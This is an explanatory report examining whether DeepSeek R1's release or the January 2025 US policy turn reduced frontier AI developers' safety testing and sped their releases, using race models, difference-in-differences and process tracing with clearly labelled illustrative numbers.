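# DeepSeek R1 and the 2025 US Policy Turn: Which Changed AI Developers' Release Speed and Safety Effort?

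## January 2025: DeepSeek R1 and the change in US policy

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text and then generates text of its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Its scores in mathematics and coding came close to those of o1, a leading model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price. On the same day Donald Trump began his second term as US president and revoked the executive order on AI safety that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed in 2023. (An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and the next president can withdraw it.)

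Critics have since argued that American AI companies began to release models faster and do less safety work. If so, the cause might be a cheap and capable Chinese rival, a government that had stopped pushing for safety, or both. The companies may also have been heading that way already. To weigh these explanations, it helps to know what changed in January 2025, and the change in US policy is easy to overstate.

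### What Washington asked of developers before R1

This report is about frontier developers, meaning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies that train models among the most capable in the world. By January 2025, they commonly published two kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it does when it finds them. A system card, which Google calls a model card, accompanies a particular model and reports the results of its safety tests. No federal statute required companies to publish either.

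Government pressure means the laws, orders, agreements and expected future rules that push developers towards safety work. Under Biden, it included both voluntary commitments and legal requirements. In 2023 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public commitments to his administration in which they welcomed outside oversight. Biden then issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, which invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel companies to share safety test results (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

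The part of Biden's executive order that mattered for developers was section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health. The company had to report its training plans and the security around them, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It also had to report who held the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model produces, and how it protected them.

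Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

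These rules only required companies to give the government information. Biden created no licence and did not specify which tests a company must run, and nothing in section 4.2 let an official delay or refuse a release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software exploits, influence operations and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The requirement may still have indirectly made developers more careful, since few would want to tell the Commerce Department that they had run no tests.

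The reporting requirement also never became routine. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed making the reporting permanent for "the world's leading AI developers" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), each company would report quarterly on what it had done and what it planned for the next six months, and the government would keep the answers confidential. The comment period closed on 11 October. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, noted in its review of Trump's first week.

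Government testing before release was voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST after the 2023 order. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

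### What R1 was

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out long working in which it can check a step, drop it and try another. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that this approach works but had kept most of its method private, whereas DeepSeek published an account of how it trained R1.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the base version of V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and reward. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. Simple rules gave each attempt a reward *r*, for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

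A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training made attempts with a positive score more likely and attempts with a negative score less likely. Nobody had to write example solutions for this stage. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first model's text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the team added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

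Its scores against o1 show where the two were level and where they were not:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider | editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
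| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

These figures come from DeepSeek. The team had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so it copied OpenAI's published results for o1, and the two columns don't come from one test under identical conditions. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also judged R1 to be on par with o1 on benchmarks.

R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1 for both input and output. Developers pay for these models by the token, a fragment of a word. DeepSeek (2025) announced prices of $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while VentureBeat gave OpenAI's prices for o1 as $15 and $60.

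R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and run its trained parameters. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and invited people to train other models on its outputs. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude were available only through their makers' or partners' services. Competitors therefore had to match a model that smaller firms could build on for free. The open release meant that DeepSeek could not withdraw the model if it proved unsafe. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can remove its protections by further training, and the filter that screens conversations on DeepSeek's own website does not come with the weights.

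Much of the alarm concerned a third number, the cost of training, which is easy to confuse with the price. DeepSeek reported that the computing for V3 cost only about $6 million. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, cautioned in its newsletter that this figure leaves out much of the cost of developing the model, and that DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's models to help train its own. In a version of their paper published after the release, Guo and colleagues put the extra computing for the R1 stage at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported its training cost. But a few million dollars covers the computing for one successful run and leaves out most of what the company had already spent on staff, chips and failed experiments.

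### The week of 20 to 27 January

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, but nothing in the text of the revocation connects the two events. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Biden's AI order as item 59 of 78 revoked actions. Its stated purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and does not mention AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the proposed rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results stopped on the day of the revocation.

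On 21 January Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a venture that planned to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. A venture of that size takes more than a day to arrange, so it was almost certainly not a response to R1, but it did show the new president's enthusiasm for building AI infrastructure. The same day, The Washington Times (2025) reported on the revocation and mentioned in passing that a Chinese firm had announced new gains in AI.

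Trump issued the replacement for Biden's policy on 23 January. *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to grant all available exemptions until they could do so. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. The order gave developers no new duties, including testing or reporting, and left unclear which of the older measures would survive. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thought that Trump might keep the parts of Biden's programme that served American leadership and cut the reporting requirements, or might repeal all the key actions and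 start afresh.

The only binding pressure Trump removed was a power to demand reports, which the Commerce Department had used for one survey, and a draft rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Developers had never been required to test models before release, and the 2023 commitments and 2024 memoranda remained voluntary after 20 January.

That accounting leaves out companies' expectations, which are harder to measure and may matter more. A company making plans in 2024 had reason to expect that regular reporting was coming, that NIST's guidance would become a standard, and that officials would notice if it cut corners. After 23 January it had reason to expect the opposite. The Safety Institute's founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left around the same time, so even voluntary testing now depended on an office that had lost its director and a White House with other priorities. The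 texts of the orders cannot show whether developers had ever given these expectations much weight.

Specialists noticed R1 quickly, but it took a week to become general news. By 24 January it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on one of the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. Then, on Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, fell 17%. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributed the drop to fears that demand for those chips would falter.

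The revocation, Stargate and the new order all came before Monday 27 January. American developers had also found out about DeepSeek's models before then, since their engineers could download R1 on the 20th and V3 had been public since December.

In this report, "competitive shock" means the sudden rise in pressure on US developers when R1 showed that a rival was close to the frontier at a much lower price. "Policy turn" means the US government's shift during 2025, shared in part by other governments, from safety requirements towards speed and competitiveness. This shift began with the January orders.

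### Release pace and safety effort

People who say that developers "raced" after R1 usually mean both release pace and safety effort. Release pace is how often a developer releases new models and how soon after training. Safety effort is the testing, safeguards, staff and published safety documents that go with a release.

A company can release a model sooner without doing less safety work, because the launch date depends on more than testing. Suppose a company finishes training and testing a model in January but plans to launch it in April, to fit a marketing calendar or to wait for enough computing power to serve customers. If a rival's release persuades it to launch in February instead, it has released the model faster without cutting any tests. Had it still been halfway through an eight-week test programme, the same decision would have cut some of the testing. An earlier launch is therefore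 a sign of weaker safety work only if the tests were still running, or if the company would have used the extra weeks to look for problems.

Safety effort can also drop without any change in release dates, if a company moves staff to other work or stops publishing results. In the weeks after R1, OpenAI documented two launches differently. On 31 January it released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and published risk ratings for it, including the company's first "Medium" for model autonomy. Three days later it launched Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, without a system card. The Center for AI Safety thought this appeared to break OpenAI's voluntary promise to publish safety reports for significant new models. Outsiders could not tell from the missing card how much testing OpenAI had done.

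The evidence on release speed is therefore better than the evidence on safety effort. Launch dates are public, but the hours a company spent testing and the tests it decided to skip usually become public only if the company or someone who worked there discloses them.

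## Why the two effects are hard to separate

DeepSeek released R1 in the same week that Trump began to change US policy, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 measures the combined effect of both, along with anything else that changed between those years. Even if every frontier developer had published a full record of its testing hours, and the hours had fallen in 2025, the records alone would not show why.

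Public health researchers often face this problem because governments tend to adopt several measures at once. *Strengthening tobacco control research* describes two difficulties in studying a single smoking policy, both of which apply to January 2025. Other policies in force may have produced part of the effect, and they may also have changed how well the policy under study works.

### What R1 could have caused

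If R1 and a policy step both reduced testing but neither caused the other, they are coincident causes, meaning separate causes that happen to occur at the same time. If R1 led to the policy step and also reduced testing directly, R1 is a confounder, a common cause that makes the policy and the reduced testing look linked even if the policy did nothing. If R1 led to the policy step, which then reduced testing, the policy is a mediator, the means by which R1 reduced testing.

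Which of these terms fits R1 depends on the policy step. Trump's party promised to repeal Biden's AI order in its 2024 platform, months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have caused the revocation, and the two are coincident causes. R1's role in later steps is less clear. Trump's advisers wrote their AI action plan after R1 had alarmed Washington and investors. If that alarm led them to favor speed more, R1 confounds any estimate of the plan's effect on testing, and the plan is one of the routes by which R1 affected testing.

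To measure the effect of the action plan, a researcher has to control for R1's direct pressure on developers. But to measure R1's total effect, she must not control for the plan, because R1 may have affected developers partly through it. Suppose R1 led to a policy step that shortened testing by a week. That week counts toward both the effect of R1 and the effect of policy, so their shares need not add up to 100%.

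Worry about Chinese AI was common in Washington and in the industry before 2025, and it may have caused both Trump's promise and the developers' hurry.

Finally, the change may have begun before either event, which is known as a pre-trend. If a developer had already cut its testing from 16 weeks to 14 and then to 12 before 2025, the January events aren't needed to explain a further cut to 10. A pre-trend is plausible here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that several safety researchers left leading companies in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety.

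### A worked example

The hardest case is the one in which both causes matter and each makes the other worse. Statisticians call this an interaction, the extra effect that two causes have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. All the numbers in this example are invented. They give the weeks that a developer spends testing a new model under four sets of conditions:

| | No competitive shock | Competitive shock |
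|---|---|---|
| Government pressure unchanged | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Policy turn | 11 weeks | 5 weeks |

Testing falls by 7 weeks when both changes happen. The competitive shock alone would cost 4 weeks and the policy turn alone would cost 1, which makes 5. The other 2 weeks are the interaction:

(12 − 5) − (12 − 8) − (12 − 11) = 2

This could happen because a developer with no close rival has little desire to cut its testing, so government scrutiny makes little difference. A developer that fears losing customers does want to cut testing, but the prospect of having to explain itself to the Commerce Department may stop it. Without that prospect, the fear of losing customers has its full effect on testing.

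Starting from the 5-week programme, undoing the competitive shock would bring testing back to 11 weeks, a gain of 6, and undoing the policy turn would bring it back to 8 weeks, a gain of 3. These gains add up to 9 weeks, more than the 7-week fall, because each includes the 2 weeks that were lost only because both causes were present. A critic of Trump could therefore truthfully say that reversing his policy would restore 3 of the 7 weeks, and a defender that the policy by itself removed only 1.

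One way to make the shares add up is to average over the order in which the causes are counted. Competition accounts for 6 weeks if counted first and 4 if counted second, an average of 5. Policy accounts for 3 or 1, an average of 2. These averages sum to 7 because the method splits the interaction equally between the two causes, but the facts don't require an equal split.

The same ambiguity appears in a much more elaborate model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three laboratories race through a period of very fast AI progress. They go faster than they would under a common rule because they are competing for a commercial prize and because each counts only a third of the catastrophic risk that its own speed adds. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the other cause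 closes 39%, and the average is 65%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, they fall to 69%, 20% and 44%, so the contest goes from being the larger cause on average to the smaller one.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the two forces are not R1 and US policy, so 65% is not an estimate of competition's share in 2025. But the split is ambiguous even in this model, where every equation is known. Researchers studying real developers can observe only the equivalent of the table's roughly 12 weeks for 2024 and 5 for 2025. They cannot observe the 8 or the 11, which they would need to divide the fall between the two forces.

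To separate the two effects, an experimenter would randomly assign developers to neither change, one of them, or both. *Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation* describes this design and explains that it was not possible for forests because governments do not choose at random where to protect them. It is not possible here either, because governments do not choose AI policy at random.

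Studies of COVID-19 restrictions had the same timing problem. Researchers often measure an event's immediate effect over an event window, the few days around it. *Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence* explains that when several restrictions overlap throughout the window, no calculation can separate their effects. It instead used differences in how strictly each country applied each measure. In Germany, no state began with limits on personal contact, and *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave* warns that its estimate for those limits is probably biased as a result. For R1, the window is a single week that contains the revocation, the replacement order and the fall in Nvidia's shares. Separating the two effects therefore requires developers that were affected more by one change than the other, or a later period in which the two changes did not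 arrive together.

### How a rival can lower safety

Theory can help identify the direction of the effect and which features of R1 might have mattered, but it cannot supply the missing numbers.

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

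Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than seeing a rival win. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

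s = μ / (en)

as long as μ is smaller than *en* (above that, teams choose total safety). More teams therefore means less safety. Each one has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by gambling.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ over the second-best team. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if the gap is larger than *e*. At that level, the second-best team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions further. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

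With μ and *e* both set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% |

Adding teams and adding information both generally raise the risk. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. For example, with μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

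R1 fits into this model in two ways. First, DeepSeek was a new entrant near the frontier, which raises *n*. But several American companies were already racing, and the table shows that adding a sixth team to five has little effect. Second, R1 was new information, which has a larger effect in the model. Suppose a leading American developer believed that its closest rival was 0.6 behind, and R1 showed that the gap was 0.2. With *e* at 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 even if its own abilities stayed the same. R1 also provided information about cost. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concluded within weeks that developers could reach high performance with far fewer resources, which meant that other rivals might close the gap too.

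A third possibility is that the two causes overlap. American developers may mind losing to a Chinese company more than losing to each other, so a Chinese rival could raise *e*. A government that describes AI as a contest for national dominance could also raise it. Policy would then be working through developers' fear of their rivals, and an executive who honestly blamed competition would also be describing an effect of policy.

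Some of the race model's assumptions fit 2025 badly. It has one race and one prize, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. When a real AI model goes wrong, users and the public may suffer much more than its developer, which gives the developer less reason for caution than the race model implies. On the other hand, the race model leaves out reputation, which gives a company that expects to sell AI models for years more reason for caution.

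*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger of running ahead of safety is low, and holding back is the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, so the same firms facing the same danger might or might not race. Each firm holds back partly because the other would respond if it broke away. If firms can hide what they have built for a while, one can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Openness about capabilities therefore helps, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues usually found. The difference seems to come from whether rivals can respond to each other. In a race that happens once, learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to hurry.

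In January 2025, American developers had no agreement with DeepSeek to hold back, and none was likely, so R1 could hardly have reassured them that DeepSeek was honoring one. This suggests that the older result is the better guide to R1, though not necessarily to competition among the American companies themselves.

The newer models give mostly the same result as the old one about the effect of adding competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety to speed. In the main version of Gan's model, laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on making models more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum allowed, when there are four.

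But competition can also raise safety where customers care about it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build products on it. Competition among the product makers generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that provides the language model may still invest too little, because it doesn't collect the full benefit. Frontier developers sell access to their models and also run products such as ChatGPT, so for some kinds of safety work the theory leaves unclear whether competition raises or lowers investment.

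There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers did a task similar to the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a penalty for a participant who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

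The preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis of the data from 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. People who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the statistical support for this was weak and depended on which other variables the analysis included.

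The researchers looked for these findings after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The volunteers also risked only their own payoffs, and R1 made American developers' lead look smaller rather than putting them behind. At most, the experiment makes it more plausible that a rival's position affects risk-taking.

### Why a safety floor matters most under pressure

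Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't race to sell untested medicines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that companies in most industries have three outside reasons to make safe products: customers prefer them, courts award damages for harm, and regulators set rules. In older industries, these limit how far safety can fall when companies race. All three are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, harm often falls on people who never bought it, and few rules exist. The argument depends on going first being an advantage, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not be true, since companies that enter a market later often do better.

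A little arithmetic shows what a legal minimum does to a competitive shock. Let *w* be the number of weeks of testing that a developer would choose for itself, and *f* the minimum that the law requires. The developer then tests for

T = max(w, f)

weeks. In the worked example, competition alone lowers *w* from 12 to 8. If the law requires 10 weeks, testing falls only to 10, so the floor absorbs half of the shock. If the law requires 6 weeks, the floor never binds. Testing falls to 8 with or without it, and repealing it changes nothing.

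A minimum testing period can start to matter when a rival appears. If a developer would test for 12 weeks without a competitive shock, someone studying the repeal of a 10-week minimum in a year without one would find no effect. If a shock then arrived, the repeal would shorten testing by 2 weeks, from 10 to 8. The two effects can interact in this way even if the developer's character and its opinion of the government stay the same.

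Biden's order set no minimum amount of testing, so *f* was zero and revoking the order removed no floor. If the revocation mattered, it did so by lowering *w*, because developers no longer expected regular reporting or binding rules. In the worked example, the single week lost to the policy turn on its own would be an effect of this kind. So would the 2 extra weeks lost to it when a developer is under competitive pressure, if the prospect of reporting had been restraining that developer.

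A minimum for safety work leaves developers free to go faster in other ways. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the laboratories also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to about 4% if a common rule also set their speed. A strict testing law in 2025 could therefore have protected safety effort while doing little to slow releases, except by making each model wait for its tests.

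A national floor also binds only companies within its jurisdiction, so no American testing law would have bound DeepSeek in China. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily and that countries may compete to have the lighter rules. A rival that is not subject to the floor gives domestic companies a reason to lobby against it, so a competitive shock can weaken the rules that would have limited its effects. Here too, policy is a mediator of R1's effect on developers.

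### Four explanations and what each predicts

Competition, policy, the two together, and earlier trends can each explain a fall in safety effort, but they should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Timing | Testimony | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The change starts within weeks of R1 and happens again when another strong rival appears | Staff mention DeepSeek, lost customers or a rival's launch date | Developers whose products R1 undercut change most, whatever their country |
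| Policy | The change follows elections, orders and agency decisions | Staff mention rules or checks that they no longer expect | Developers that answer mainly to Washington change more than those under stricter governments |
| Both together | The largest change comes when a close rival and a permissive government are both present | Staff describe pressure to hurry and nothing to hold it back | Developers exposed to both change by more than the separate effects add up to |
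| Earlier trends | The decline begins in 2024 or before and does not steepen in January 2025 | Staff describe similar cuts before R1 | Exposed and less exposed developers decline at the same rate |

Timing is of limited help in separating the two effects because companies act on what they expect. After Trump won the November 2024 election, developers could see that Biden's order would probably be revoked. DeepSeek released V3 in December. A fall in testing that began that month could therefore reflect the expected policy change, competition, or a trend that started earlier. Very quick changes do favour the competition explanation, because a company can bring a launch forward in days but takes longer to shrink a safety team that the law no longer seems likely to require. But a launch soon after R1 may already have been scheduled. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, and the date alone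 is not enough to tell whether the company had already planned it.

The kind of safety work developers cut may be better evidence of the cause than the timing of the cuts. If competition was the cause, developers should have first cut work that delays a launch, such as long tests on a finished model. If policy was the cause, they should have first cut work that Biden's officials had asked for or seemed likely to ask for, such as test results on biological weapons or early access for government testers. These categories partly overlap, since waiting for government testers can also delay a launch. Research on future risks seems to fit neither, since it does not delay a release and Biden's order did not require it.

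Release speed gives another way to separate the two effects. Biden's order gave officials no power to delay a model, so revoking it should have had little effect on launch dates. Competition from R1 should have affected both release speed and safety effort. If developers released models no faster after January 2025 but published less about their safety, competition alone would be a poor explanation. If they released models faster but did the same amount of testing, that would be evidence against policy as the main cause.

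### Comparing developers that felt the change with those that did not

Economists have a standard way to compare groups that an event affected to different degrees. Difference-in-differences takes the change over time in an exposed group and subtracts the change in a less exposed one:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally, including any shared trend. Public health researchers therefore use the method when they cannot run a randomised trial, as *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* describes.

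In the invented example, an American developer's testing falls from 12 weeks to 5. A European developer that also competes with R1, but under unchanged rules, cuts its testing from 12 weeks to 8. The difference between the two changes is (5 − 12) − (8 − 12) = −3 weeks, made up of 1 week from the policy turn alone and 2 from its interaction with competition from R1. The comparison therefore measures the policy turn's effect on a developer already under competitive pressure, but not the effect it would have had by itself.

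R1's effect is harder to measure by comparing two groups of developers, because the news reached every frontier developer in the world at about the same time. If R1 affected both groups equally, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect, and even a large effect can come out as zero. Policy has a milder version of this problem. European developers sell to Americans and pay attention to Washington, and several other governments also began to favor speed in 2025, so the policy turn probably affected the comparison group too. That would make the measured effect of American policy too small.

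The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand and, if they did, usually accept the result. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) describes this as standard practice and shows how it can mislead. If the groups were already drifting apart, the studies that miss the drift are an unrepresentative sample, and their estimates can be further from the truth than if nobody had checked.

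*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that two groups can move in parallel for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the event. A check for parallel movement will also often miss a real difference when it uses few observations. This is a serious problem here because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and each releases a few major models a year.

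*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes a test that does not require the groups to have moved in parallel. It measures how far the groups drifted apart in each earlier period and ranks the change after the event among those drifts, so a steady difference between the groups does not distort the result. But the test needs a long history. With eight earlier quarters, even the largest possible change would rank first out of nine, which would happen by chance about one time in nine. Social scientists usually want a probability nearer one in twenty.

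### Tracing a decision through documents

With so few companies, it may be more useful to look closely at a single decision than to average over many. Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher checks which explanation fits each piece of evidence, such as a memo, a date or an interview. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) treats each piece of evidence as a test and classifies it by whether an explanation must pass to survive, and whether passing is enough to confirm the explanation.

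A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass. R1 could have caused a developer to shorten a test programme only if the people who shortened it already knew about R1, so it can't explain a decision made in October 2024. The loss of Biden's reporting rule could have caused the cut only if the rule applied to the developer or the developer expected it to. Passing these tests proves little, because nearly everyone in the industry knew about both R1 and the revocation by the end of January 2025.

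A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. An internal message from early February 2025 with orders to finish testing in half the time "because of DeepSeek" would be such evidence for competition. A message with permission to skip the biological weapons tests because nobody would now ask for the results would be such evidence for policy. Most such messages stay private, so not finding one doesn't rule out either explanation.

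Finding a message that attributes a cut in testing to DeepSeek is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that DeepSeek did or did not cause a particular cut. If it did, there is a 10% chance that a message saying so will become public. If it didn't, there is a 1% chance that a misleading one will. Finding the message raises the probability that DeepSeek was the cause from 50% to about 91%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to about 48%. The absence of a message would be much stronger evidence if companies routinely published their reasons for changing a test schedule, but they do not.

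Some evidence is weaker than both kinds. For example, a developer may have complained in public about Chinese competition in the same month that it published a thinner system card. Collier calls such evidence a straw in the wind. It makes competition a slightly more likely explanation without confirming it. The strongest kind, a doubly decisive test, would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others. Such tests are rare in any field, and one is hard to imagine for 2025 because the explanations do not exclude each other.

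In a 2019 note, Collier acknowledged that his original scheme treated rival explanations as if only one could be true, when several may operate together. The "because of DeepSeek" message would therefore rule out policy as the only cause, but it would not show that the same manager would have given the same order if a federal agency had still been expecting a report. That would require a witness who could say what the company would have done with the rule in place, and few people would know.

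## Policy documents: did R1 change what governments did?

R1 can confound the effect of a policy on developers only if it helped bring that policy about. A decision that officials announced before R1's release cannot be a response to it. Mentions of DeepSeek or China in officials' explanations are weaker evidence than dates, because in the spring of 2025 anyone who wanted lighter rules had a reason to mention DeepSeek, whether or not it had changed their mind.

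Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the officials whom R1 influenced would mention it, and so would 60% of those who would have acted the same way without it. If a researcher starts with a 50% probability that R1 mattered, a mention raises it only to about 57%, and no mention lowers it to about 33%.

### A promise from 2023

Trump pledged to revoke Biden's AI order more than a year before R1's release. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him telling a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it on "Day One". The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, as Fortune (2024) reported. It objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, complaints that don't depend on a strong Chinese rival.

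The replacement order of 23 January came three days after R1, but the date alone does not show whether R1 prompted it. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), presents the order as Trump keeping his promise. Fortune (2025) noted the next day that the order's wording echoed the campaign's, and quoted Eric Gastfriend, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

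Given that description, R1 could have influenced the action plan, because Trump had set a direction and a deadline for it but his advisers had yet to decide its contents.

### The "wake-up call"

On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He added that a cheaper way of building AI could be "very much a positive development", as The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants* reported. He was talking about what companies should do and announced no policy. Still, his call to be "laser-focused on competing to win" may have made developers think they had more to lose by coming second.

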